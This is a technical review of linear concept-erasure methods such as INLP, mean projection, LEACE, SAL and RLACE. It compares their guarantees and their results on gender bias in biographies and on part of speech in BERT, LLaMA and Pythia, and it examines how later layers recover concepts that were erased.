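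The papers do not all define guarding in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues required that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the most common class, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues used a similar definition. The equal-means theorem does not guarantee this. Its implications for fairness are also limited, because decisions usually depend on a cutoff, and *LEACE* shows only that class means are equal exactly when every linear score has the same average in each class. In the example, a rule that accepts everyone above zero accepts two-thirds of class B and one-third of class A.

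Later processing can expose the concept too. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a classifier with several output classes can still leak a two-class concept, even when trained on activations in which that concept is guarded. If the classifier has only two output classes, the leakage has an upper bound.

An ordinary probe may miss all of this. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that logistic regression, trained to its optimum on the data used for the erasure, must output a constant score. Chance performance there only confirms the algebra. The guarantee covers only that sample, so a useful check needs new data. The GloVe classifier's accuracy was close to chance with all three classes and with two, which suggests that extreme cases like the one above did not matter much there.

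### Outliers and the Tukey median

A few outliers can shift the class averages enough to make mean projection fail in practice, even though it still satisfies the theorem. Suppose class A has 99 points at (−1, 0) and one at (−1, 200), and class B has 100 points at (1, 0). The outlier moves the average of A to (−1, 2), so the difference between the averages is (2, −2), which is 45° away from the direction that separates nearly all the points. Removing this tilted direction makes the averages coincide, but a threshold along the remaining direction still classifies 199 of the 200 points correctly.

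Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, which replaces each average with a Tukey median. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of data points that lie on one side of a flat boundary through it, counting any on the boundary. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. In one dimension it is the ordinary median.

In the example, the Tukey medians are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the method deletes the first coordinate. All the points except the outlier then coincide, and the best linear classifier gets only 101 of 200 right. But the averages still differ, so this projection does not satisfy the loss-based definition of guardedness that mean projection satisfied.

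The Tukey method guarantees that, after the projection, any linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two medians' depths. The projection puts both medians at the same point. Shifting the classifier's boundary, without turning it, until it passes through that point leaves each class with at least as many points on the wrong side as the depth of its median. Shifting the boundary back can correct the errors in one class but not in both, so the other class still has at least as many errors as its median's depth.

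This guarantee is weak in many dimensions. The Tukey median of n points in d dimensions has a depth of at least n/(d + 1), which is 25 for 7,500 words in 300 dimensions. A classifier could still be right on all but 25 of the 15,000 gendered words. No other way of choosing a single direction can guarantee more errors, because Haghighatkhah and colleagues also constructed classes of this size for which some linear classifier makes at most 25 errors, whichever direction one deletes. Exact Tukey medians also require a great deal of computation in 300 dimensions, so the researchers tested only mean projection and recommend it for practical use.

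Outliers occur in the activations of real networks. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compared the mean activation with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, in 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The two agreed closely in 15 models. In the other four, a few outlying tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long, and in three of these they also changed its direction sharply. These means were taken over all inputs, however, and if both classes contain similar outliers, much of the effect cancels when one class's mean is subtracted from the other's.

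Bad labels can have little effect on the direction between class means. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, calculated class-mean gaps for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, in three chat models. They steered the models by adding the gap to the activations rather than projecting it out, but the direction is calculated in the same way. Steering mostly kept working when 10–20% of the training examples were corrupted. Swapped labels and random sentences mainly shortened the gap and hardly changed its direction. Mean projection uses only the direction, so errors of this kind should barely affect it.

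Examples of a different behaviour did rotate the gap. By the sine formula, mean projection along a direction that is 10° off leaves 17% of the true gap in place. Anderson and colleagues repaired much of the damage by replacing the ordinary average with an estimator that gives less weight to points far from the centre. Most of the other robust estimators they tried did not help, and even this one was unreliable when the unwanted behaviour was similar to the intended one.

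## Gender in biographies, removed by a closed-form formula

Mean projection makes the class averages equal by deleting one direction, but infinitely many other linear maps would do the same. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. Its main test on gender used BERT's activations for short biographies, from which a classifier predicts each person's profession.

### How LEACE computes the edit

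*LEACE* looks for the matrix P and constant vector b that minimise the mean squared distance between x and Px + b, on the condition that the edited activations have zero covariance with the label. By the equal-means theorem, this condition is linear guardedness. The solution needs only the mean activation μ, the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, and the covariances between the activations and the label. It has five steps:

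1. Subtract μ from the activation.
2. Whiten the result by multiplying it by W = Σ^(−1/2). Across the data, the new coordinates all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
3. Keep only the part that lies along the whitened directions that covary with the label. Call this orthogonal projection Q.
4. Undo the whitening by multiplying by W⁻¹.
5. Subtract what is left from the original activation.

In one line,

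r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ).

The subtracted term averages zero, so the overall mean stays where it was.

Whitening makes the smallest change easy to find. Each coordinate of the edited activation is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the mean squared change equals the sum of the squared changes to the weights. We then rotate the whitened axes so that those that covary with the label come first. The condition forces the weights on these axes to zero and leaves the other weights free, so the change is smallest when the other weights stay the same.

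This argument treats each coordinate of the activation separately, so the same P is best no matter how we weight the coordinates when measuring the change. Stretching the space made INLP run many extra rounds in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but LEACE gives the same result whether we stretch the space before or after erasing.

With two classes, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − s(x)δ, where s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

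LEACE therefore moves every activation along the class-mean gap δ, as mean projection does, but the distance depends on the activation's score along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of the linear classifier with the lowest squared error. If INLP used that classifier, it would delete the direction Σ⁻¹δ instead.

### Why the best projection is oblique

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and only the first covaries with the concept. Mean projection sets the first feature to zero, which is a mean squared change of 1.

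This discards more than necessary. The second feature, x₂, does not covary with the concept but predicts x₁ fairly well, and the best linear prediction is 0.8x₂. LEACE therefore replaces x₁ with 0.8x₂. The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − 0.8x₂)², which is 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8² = 0.36. The formula gives the same replacement, since δ lies along (1, 0) and Σ⁻¹δ along (1, −0.8).

On a graph, both methods move each point horizontally. Orthogonal projection moves it to the vertical axis, while LEACE moves it to the line x₁ = 0.8x₂, which runs through the middle of the cloud. Orthogonal projection finds the nearest point in a given subspace, as Ravfogel and colleagues argued for INLP, but LEACE can use a different subspace because linear guardedness only determines which direction must be removed. A projection is called oblique when the subspace where the points land is not at right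 angles to the deleted direction.

A newly trained classifier gains little from LEACE's smaller change. Mean projection produces (0, x₂) and LEACE produces (0.8x₂, x₂), and both contain exactly the information in x₂. The same holds for any two-class concept, because both methods delete the same direction δ. LEACE has the advantage when the edited activations are fed to a classifier or network that isn't retrained, since its weights were tuned to features with their usual values.

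Oblique projections can also lengthen a vector, which orthogonal ones never do. In the example, (0, 2) becomes (1.6, 2). When Belrose and colleagues erased a concept at every layer of a network, the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. They solved this by using a weighted average of the LEACE matrix and an orthogonal projection. Both matrices delete δ, so their average does too, and the guarantee still holds.

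### A smaller edit for known labels

LEACE needs labels to fit the formula but not to apply it. If the label of every input is known at run time, an even smaller edit is possible. In a blog post on this variant, called Oracle LEACE, EleutherAI derives it by predicting the activation from the label with linear regression and subtracting the prediction, apart from a constant that preserves the overall mean. For a concept with labels 0 and 1, where class 1 makes up a share p of the data, the result is

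x′ = x + (p − z)δ.

If the two classes are equally common, each moves halfway towards the other. Suppose their averages on the first feature in the example above are 1 apart. Every point then moves by 0.5, so the mean squared change is 0.25, compared with 0.36 for LEACE.

Oracle LEACE's edit depends on the label, so it can add information about the label to the activations. For example, if a feature takes only whole-number values and its class averages differ by 0.6, Oracle LEACE adds 0.3 to every value in one class and subtracts 0.3 from every value in the other. The averages now agree, but the digit after the decimal point reveals the class. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited by Oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends Oracle LEACE only for networks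 that have finished training. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label, because it computes its output from the activation alone.

### Two other routes to the class-mean gap

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced SAL, which applies singular value decomposition to the matrix of covariances between activation coordinates and labels. This finds the direction that covaries most with the labels, then the next at right angles to it, and so on. SAL deletes the top k of these directions with an orthogonal projection. On BERT's activations for the biographies, computing the projection took 0.35 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for INLP.

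With two classes, one deletion should be enough, but SAL needed two. After one deletion from the GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier still predicted gender perfectly, and after two its accuracy was 50.2%. The most likely explanation is that the software did not subtract the overall mean, although the derivation assumes a mean of zero. The matrix would then have one column pointing towards each class average, and its top direction would mostly reflect what the two averages have in common. The first deletion would therefore have had little to do with gender, and only the second would have removed the difference between the averages.

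In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) set up a game between a linear predictor and a projection that deletes k dimensions. Their method, RLACE, alternates between adjusting the predictor to lower its loss on the concept and adjusting the projection to raise that loss. Searching over projections directly is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so RLACE searches the larger set that includes such averages. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) contrasts RLACE's fixed number of dimensions with INLP's round-by-round construction.

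Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues solved the game exactly for squared error. The best direction to delete is the covariance between the activations and the label, which for two classes is the direction of δ. They also proved that INLP generally deletes more dimensions than necessary in this case, because its first round removes the best regressor instead. The equal-means theorem, published a year later, extends the answer to other convex losses. For a two-class concept, subtracting the two class averages therefore gives the direction that RLACE looks for through a long optimisation.

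RLACE seems to find a single dimension in BERT's activations that a linear classifier needs to predict gender. Deleting that dimension lowered the classifier's accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the majority gender. One round of INLP lowered accuracy only to 99.0%, and INLP needed about 100 dimensions to match RLACE. On GloVe, removing one dimension was also enough for both RLACE and mean projection.

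### Results on the biographies

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web in 2019. Ravfogel and colleagues used 393,423 of them, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. Each biography's activation is a list of 768 numbers, taken from BERT's last layer at a marker that precedes the text.

The usual measure of bias is the true-positive-rate (TPR) gap. If a classifier recognises 75% of male surgeons as surgeons but only 60% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.15. The table gives the root mean square of this gap over all professions, which counts large gaps more heavily.

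| Method | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, 300 classifiers | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| Mean projection, 28 projections | 74.7% → 75.2% | 0.153 → 0.087 |
| SAL, two dimensions | 80% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| RLACE, one dimension | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| INLP, 100 dimensions, in the RLACE paper | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |
| LEACE, old profession classifier | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
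| LEACE, retrained profession classifier | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

The rows are hard to compare because the experiments differ. The RLACE paper first compressed the activations to 300 dimensions, and Shao and colleagues used only 115,000 biographies. The 300-classifier version of INLP and mean projection erased gender within each profession, while the other methods erased it across the whole dataset. Even before any erasure, the TPR gap ranges from 0.145 to 0.21 for what should be nearly the same classifier.

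The pre-erasure figures for mean projection are especially doubtful. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report an original accuracy of 74.7%, about six points lower than Ravfogel and colleagues found on the same data. They also report a 52.2% drop in the TPR gap, which implies an original gap of 0.182 rather than 0.153. Their summary gives the final gap as 0.083 instead of 0.087. The apparent rise in accuracy after erasure is therefore weak evidence that mean projection did no damage.

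Comparisons within a single paper are safer. In the RLACE paper, INLP lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 points and RLACE by 0.3, with similar TPR gaps. Shao and colleagues found that INLP lowered accuracy from 80% to 69% and the TPR gap to 0.06, compared with 0.09 for SAL. In Haghighatkhah and colleagues' experiments, INLP also had a smaller TPR gap (0.065) and slightly lower accuracy (74.7%) than mean projection. INLP's smaller gaps may partly be a side effect of the damage, since a classifier with no information about professions would treat women and men alike.

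RLACE also deleted 100 dimensions, but profession accuracy fell only to 77.3%, compared with 71.9% for INLP, so the number of deleted dimensions does not fully explain INLP's drop. INLP's directions must have carried more information about professions. This is plausible because some professions employ mostly women, so information about professions can help a classifier predict gender from biographies.

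### Why retraining brought the TPR gap back

The smaller TPR gap for LEACE, 0.084, evidently comes from a profession classifier that was trained before the erasure. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited activations, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the TPR gap rose to 0.158, about two thirds of the way back to its original value. They don't explain these changes.

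The probable cause is that LEACE makes the average activation the same for all women and all men, while the TPR gap compares women and men in the same profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted in their INLP paper that a whole dataset can be guarded for gender while the nurses in it are not, so they trained each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. Haghighatkhah and colleagues likewise deleted 28 class-mean gaps, one for each profession.

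Equal averages across the whole dataset can even require women and men in the same profession to have different scores. Suppose that 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and that the proportions are reversed for the men. One feature is 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, and another is 1 for women and 0 for men. The surgeon feature plus 0.6 times the gender feature averages 0.8 for both genders, and only this combination and its multiples have equal averages. LEACE therefore leaves only this combination. A male surgeon scores 1 and a female surgeon 1.6, so a classifier that uses the score to recognise professions also responds to gender.

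The old profession classifier was trained with other cues available, so it probably relied little on mixtures like this one. The retrained classifier can use only the cues that remain after erasure. Some newer erasers avoid this problem by taking the task label into account.

Most of the other results fit this explanation. The 300-classifier version of INLP, which worked within professions, still had a TPR gap of only 0.095 after retraining. RLACE worked on the whole dataset, and its gap fell by only a quarter. SAL is an exception because its TPR gap more than halved after retraining, even though it also worked on the whole dataset. Differences between the profession classifiers may therefore also matter.

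### What survives in new data

LEACE makes the average activation the same for each gender in the data used to fit it. Some difference remains on new biographies because sample averages only approximate the true averages.

To calculate the size of the error in a simple case, suppose the activations have 768 uncorrelated dimensions, each with variance 1 within each class, and there are 1,000 examples per class. In each dimension, each class average has a variance of 1/1,000, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/1,000. Summed over 768 dimensions, this is 1.536, so the estimated gap is typically off by √1.536, or about 1.24. The error has a random direction, which in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the true gap.

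The estimated gap is therefore tilted, and the sine formula from the previous section shows how much of the true gap mean projection leaves behind:

| True class-mean gap | Left after one projection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.20 |

If the activations are normally distributed and the true gap is 2, the best possible linear probe classifies 84% of examples correctly. After the projection, a probe along the leftover direction would still classify about 70% of new examples correctly. LEACE also has to estimate the covariance matrix, which adds error.

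The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. With 128,000 examples per class, roughly what the training biographies provide, the error would be 0.11. Erasing gender separately in each profession loses some of the advantage of a large dataset, because the rarer professions have far fewer examples.

Additional rounds of erasure may mostly remove directions that reflect noise, which is a reasonable inference, though these experiments do not test it directly. Suppose the true gap is 1 and each round of mean projection uses 1,000 new examples per class. The first round leaves a gap of 0.78. This is smaller than the typical error of 1.24, so the direction estimated in the second round is mostly noise, and deleting it leaves 0.66. After ten rounds, 0.36 is left and ten dimensions are gone. A single round using all 10,000 examples per class would also leave 0.36 but remove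 only one dimension. Repeating the projection on the original examples would change nothing, since their class averages are already equal.

An experiment by Shao and colleagues supports this. They erased race from the activations of a network that reads tweets, then trained a classifier to predict whether each tweet was positive or negative. When all 100,000 tweets had race labels, accuracy was 76% after either INLP or SAL. When only 5,000 had labels, accuracy stayed at 76% after SAL but fell to 57% after INLP, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. INLP also lowered the TPR gap to 0.02 with 5,000 labels, but Shao and colleagues could not tell whether it had removed the bias or merely corrupted the activations.

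## Part of speech, removed from one layer and from every layer

Amnesic probing passes the edited activations back into the language model, rather than to a separate classifier as in the biography experiments. The drop in the model's accuracy then measures how much it uses the deleted concept, but only if the deletion removes little else. The drop is also harder to interpret when the concept is deleted early in the network, because later layers may compute it again.

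### Part of speech in BERT's last layer

Elazar and colleagues use two controls to interpret a drop in BERT's accuracy. The first deletes random directions. If this lowers accuracy as much, the drop is no evidence that BERT uses the property. The second gives the labels back to the model, and if accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the drop.

Coarse part of speech, which has 12 categories such as noun and verb, passed both controls. When INLP deleted 264 directions from BERT's last layer, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Returning the part-of-speech labels raised accuracy to 97.3%, which is higher than the original because the label is an extra clue about the word.

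These accuracies are high because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, INLP lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random deletions lowered it only to 54.6%. The loss was mainly on function words. Accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the" and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In the sentences they inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a". Random deletions did not lower accuracy on determiners, so this pattern is better evidence than the overall drop that BERT uses part of speech.

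### The same test with fewer deletions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the test with mean projection and LEACE in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They tested coarse part of speech, a finer version with 45 categories, and syntactic dependency, the relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. The table gives BERT's accuracy when the model could see the word.

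| Deleted from BERT's last layer | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP (779, 765 and 240 directions) | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection (41, 45 and 12 directions) | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE (41, 45 and 12 directions) | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
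| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

With INLP, the random deletions did more harm than the real one for both dependency and fine part of speech, so the test gives no evidence that BERT uses either property. With mean projection or LEACE, the real deletion always did more harm than the random one. The conclusion therefore depends on the erasure method.

The comparison between INLP and the random control can depend on how long INLP runs. Elazar and colleagues stopped after 585 directions for fine part of speech, and their random control still reached 56.5%, well above INLP's 12.3%. In the later experiment, INLP needed 765 directions, and the random control collapsed.

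The more precise methods still reduced accuracy on function words. Mean projection and LEACE each lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points when they erased coarse part of speech, but neither changed accuracy on verbs. INLP lowered accuracy on verbs by 10 points and on nouns by 16, and most of that loss was probably collateral damage. The samples for some categories seem to have been very small, so these figures are rough.

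When the word was hidden, erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 6.5 points with LEACE and by 23.7 points with INLP. Most of the drop INLP causes in BERT's accuracy on its normal task therefore seems to have little to do with the part-of-speech information that a linear probe can detect.

### Why 779 directions do not fit into 768 dimensions

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so the 779 directions that the classifiers supplied (19 rounds times 41 classes) cannot all be independent, and many must have overlapped. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent dimensions they occupy. It fell by 629, from 739 before the edit to about 110.

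Random directions hardly ever overlap in this way. Any 768 of them almost certainly span the whole space, so deleting 779 turns every activation into the zero vector. BERT's output layer then predicts the same word every time, and that word is presumably correct 4.7% of the time. The other experiments support this explanation. In the tests with hidden words, accuracy was 4.67% when Elazar and colleagues deleted 820 random directions and when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues deleted 900, the same as after 779.

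The dependency control therefore compared an activation with about 110 dimensions left to one with none, so it's not surprising that INLP did less harm. A fairer control would have deleted about 629 random directions.

The cosine similarity between old and new activations fits the same account. Deleting k random directions should leave an average similarity of about √(1 − k/768), where 1 means the vector's direction is unchanged. This gives 0.83 for 240 directions and 0.97 for 41, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the same values. For 779 random directions they measured −0.04, effectively no similarity. Erasing dependency left a similarity of 0.31 with INLP, 0.83 with mean projection and 0.92 with LEACE.

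The measured ranks are approximate. When mean projection erased coarse part of speech, the measured rank rose by 17, although a linear map cannot increase rank. The more likely cause is that the software counts only dimensions whose variation exceeds a tiny fraction of the largest one's. Deleting a dominant direction lowers that threshold, so more of the small dimensions count. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest instead that the projection removed noise. A difference of a dozen or two dimensions between methods therefore means little, but a drop of 629 is far too large to explain this way.

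### Putting the labels back

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues returned the dependency labels and retrained the output layer, accuracy reached 87.1% after INLP, 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE. INLP had therefore destroyed information that the labels could not replace.

After retraining, BERT's accuracy was almost the same with mean projection and LEACE, although it had been seven points higher with LEACE before retraining. This fits the earlier point that both methods leave the same information in the activations, and that LEACE's smaller change helps mainly when nothing is retrained.

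About half of the 14.6-point drop under mean projection therefore came from giving the old output layer unfamiliar inputs. LEACE's 7.3-point drop is a better estimate of how much BERT relies on dependency, though part of it may have the same cause. The control with returned labels also has a weakness, because retraining can repair damage unrelated to the labels.

### Removing part of speech at one layer at a time

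Belrose and colleagues ran their own version of the test with 18 part-of-speech tags. After 20 rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the most along which 18 class averages can differ.

When an erasure is incomplete, the drop in accuracy can understate how much the model depends on the concept, even though collateral damage makes the drop larger. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that erasure in pretrained models brought a new probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 settings, so it treats the drops in performance as lower bounds on that dependence.

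Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and let the rest of the network run. The effect on word prediction was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11 when they used LEACE, but largest at layer 6 when they used INLP. They conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

Another explanation is that deletions at early layers do not last. Elazar and colleagues tested this by deleting coarse part of speech at one layer and training new probes on all the later ones. After a deletion at any of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than usual. After a deletion at a higher layer, they were 16.6 to 46.4 points less accurate. An early deletion may therefore have little effect on the output because the layers after it recompute part of speech, even if BERT's early layers use it.

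The trend reversed when the word was hidden from BERT. After a deletion at the second layer, probes at later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, not far above the 31.8% from always guessing the most common part of speech. Elazar and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps later layers can easily recover a word's part of speech from the word itself when it is visible, but have only the context to use when it is hidden.

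*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether LEACE has more effect at later layers because it deletes more of the activation there. It compared erasing negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT with random deletions that removed the same amount of variance. It measured how much closer each edit brought pairs of sentences that differ in little besides the concept. Erasing negation shrank the distance by 3.2% at layer 3 and by 9.9% at layer 11, while the random deletions changed it by less than 1%. The size of the deletion therefore does not explain the larger effect at later layers. However, 3 of 11 checks for effects on other abilities failed.

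### Concept scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues erase a concept at every layer to stop later layers from bringing it back, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They argue that INLP cannot be used this way because it would delete dozens or hundreds of dimensions at each layer, which would turn a language model's output into nonsense.

Erasers can fail if they are fitted at each layer using one run of the unedited network and then all switched on together, because each eraser changes the activations that the next one receives. For example, suppose activations have two numbers. Half of class A is at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1), while all of class B is at (−1, 0). The next layer keeps the first number and replaces the second with zero if it is negative, a common operation in neural networks. In the unedited network, the class averages after that layer are (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0), so mean projection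 fitted there deletes the direction (2, 0.5).

Suppose that an eraser also acts before the layer. The class averages there differ only in the first number, so the eraser sets that number to zero. Class A is then at (0, 1) and (0, −1), class B is at (0, 0), and their averages are equal. But the layer turns (0, −1) into (0, 0), which moves the average of class A to (0, 0.5). The new gap between the averages is almost at right angles to the gap in the unedited network, (2, 0.5), so the projection fitted to that network leaves 97% of the new gap. A projection fitted to the edited activations removes all of it.

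The two classes still differed in spread, and the nonlinear step used in the layer converted that into a new gap between their averages. A purely linear layer would have kept the averages equal. Linear guardedness at one layer therefore does not carry over to the next.

Concept scrubbing fits the erasers in order. It computes the activations at the first layer, fits LEACE to them, edits them, and runs the edited activations through that layer. It then fits a new eraser to the result and continues to the last layer. Storing the activations took up to 500 gigabytes in these experiments. Recomputing them instead saves this space, but the computing time grows with the square of the number of layers.

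Fitting LEACE to each layer in order removes the residual linear information, at least on the data used for the fit, but damage still accumulates. LEACE makes the smallest possible change to the activations that reach a layer. Earlier edits have already altered those activations, and nothing moves them back towards what the unedited network would have computed.

### How much of the rise in loss is due to part of speech?

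Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from three LLaMA models and four Pythia models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens, labelled by an automatic tagger, and measured the loss on another four million. For the random control, they deleted a random subspace of the same dimension at every layer. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, regardless of context. All figures are in bits per byte.

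| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

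LLaMA 7B's rise of 1.04 bits means that it gives each byte of the true text, on average, about half the probability it gave before. After SAL, it gives about a sixth of the original probability.

Belrose and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech. The random control shows that deleting 17 or so random directions at each layer does not have this effect. But it matches only the number of directions, not their variance, so it is lenient here too.

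SAL and LEACE both make the class averages equal at every layer, but SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits, about two and a half times as much as LEACE. The extra 1.51 bits are therefore hard to attribute to the removal of part of speech. Some of this damage may occur because SAL has no constant term, so it also deletes part of the overall average, which shifts every activation by the same amount. This shift removes no information about the individual word, but the next layer's weights are not tuned to it.

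LEACE causes damage too, as the last column shows. A model that had lost part of speech but otherwise worked properly could still predict from word frequencies. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than word frequencies alone. Pythia 6.9B lost 2.93 bits in total, and at least 0.91 of those must come from the network malfunctioning on unusual activations. For the LLaMA models, the loss after LEACE stayed well below the frequency baseline, so this comparison can't set a minimum for the damage.

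Among the LLaMA models, the loss after LEACE rises with size, while the original loss falls. Larger models may depend more on part of speech, but they also have more layers and so undergo more edits, which could explain the rise.

### Scrubbing narrower concepts

Part of speech is a broad concept, and nearly every sentence depends on it. Belrose and colleagues therefore called for tests on narrower concepts, whose removal should change the model's behaviour in predictable ways. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) ran such tests in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, using small transformers with three encoder and three decoder layers. They trained one to translate English into Japanese and another to convert English into logical formulas.

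In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The test sentences attached them to subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". The full networks almost always failed on these, so Kumon and Yanaka pruned the weights to find a subnetwork that did better. Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero. Scrubbing only the boundaries of phrases that describe direct objects improved its accuracy, especially on logical formulas. General damage is unlikely to improve accuracy, so this deletion seems to have removed a tendency the network had learned from its training sentences.

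They also trained a linear probe on the last encoder layer to translate individual words, a task that requires no grammar. The probe's accuracy measures collateral damage more directly than language-model loss does. In the unpruned translation network, the probe translated every content word correctly in 90.1% of sentences before scrubbing, 88.8% after the removal of phrase boundaries and 90.0% after the removal of dependencies. In the pruned network for the subject sentences, removing phrase boundaries lowered this share from 88.0% to 81.2%.

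Their check for residual information is less convincing. After almost every kind of scrubbing, a new linear probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences, and the highest score was 9.7%. But a probe that labels 60% of words correctly, with independent errors, would get a whole ten-word sentence right only 0.6% of the time, so a good deal of information could remain even when the score is near zero.

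### How later layers bring a concept back

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Deleting a concept at one layer changes the sum at that point, but later layers can add the concept back if they can compute it from what remains.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, found that a property deleted from one layer could be recovered in the next. Their model has 12 layers and estimates the distance of galaxies from images and brightness measurements. They used LEACE to delete information about how spread out a galaxy looks from the first layer's output, averaged over the image patches and other inputs. A linear probe explained 90.3% of the variation in this property before the deletion and none after it. After the second layer's attention step, a new probe explained 90.9%,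 compared with 91.2% in the unedited model.

The average over patches was guarded, but individual patches may still have carried the information. Attention gives patches unequal weight, so this is a likely route for the recovery, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it. The recovery was also incomplete in one respect. At the end of the network, a probe for the galaxy's redshift, a proxy for distance, explained 5.4 points less of the variation, compared with 1.1 points less when they fitted the eraser to shuffled labels. So the model had used the deleted direction for something that the rebuilt version did not fully replace, and a probe for the concept alone would have missed this.

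*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) found a similar dependence on depth in merged models, which combine the weights of separately trained networks. The deleted component was the interference between the merged parts. By the output, it had regrown to 94% of its original size after a deletion at layer 14 and to 84% after one at layer 20. Deletions at layers 20 to 25 accounted for all of the effect on behaviour, and those at layers 3 and 8 had practically none. Interference is not a concept in the text, but the result fits the one for part of speech in BERT, where LEACE also had its largest effect near the end of the network.

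Later layers can also make up for a deletion without restoring the concept itself. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might have encouraged backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, across ordinary text and found that compensation was widespread but imperfect and noisy.

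In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of this "self-repair" is not a reaction. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score of the correct answer, and a later neuron responds to the first by subtracting 3. Deleting the first neuron removes both contributions, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The later neuron seems to compensate for 3 points of the loss only because the signal it was opposing is gone.

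To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal in these neurons by degrees instead of only deleting it. Of 81 later components whose weights relate to words for truth or falsity, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at other strengths reasonably well. A backup that switches on only after a loss would not produce such a line. The evidence comes from one task and one position in the text, so it may not cover every case of self-repair.

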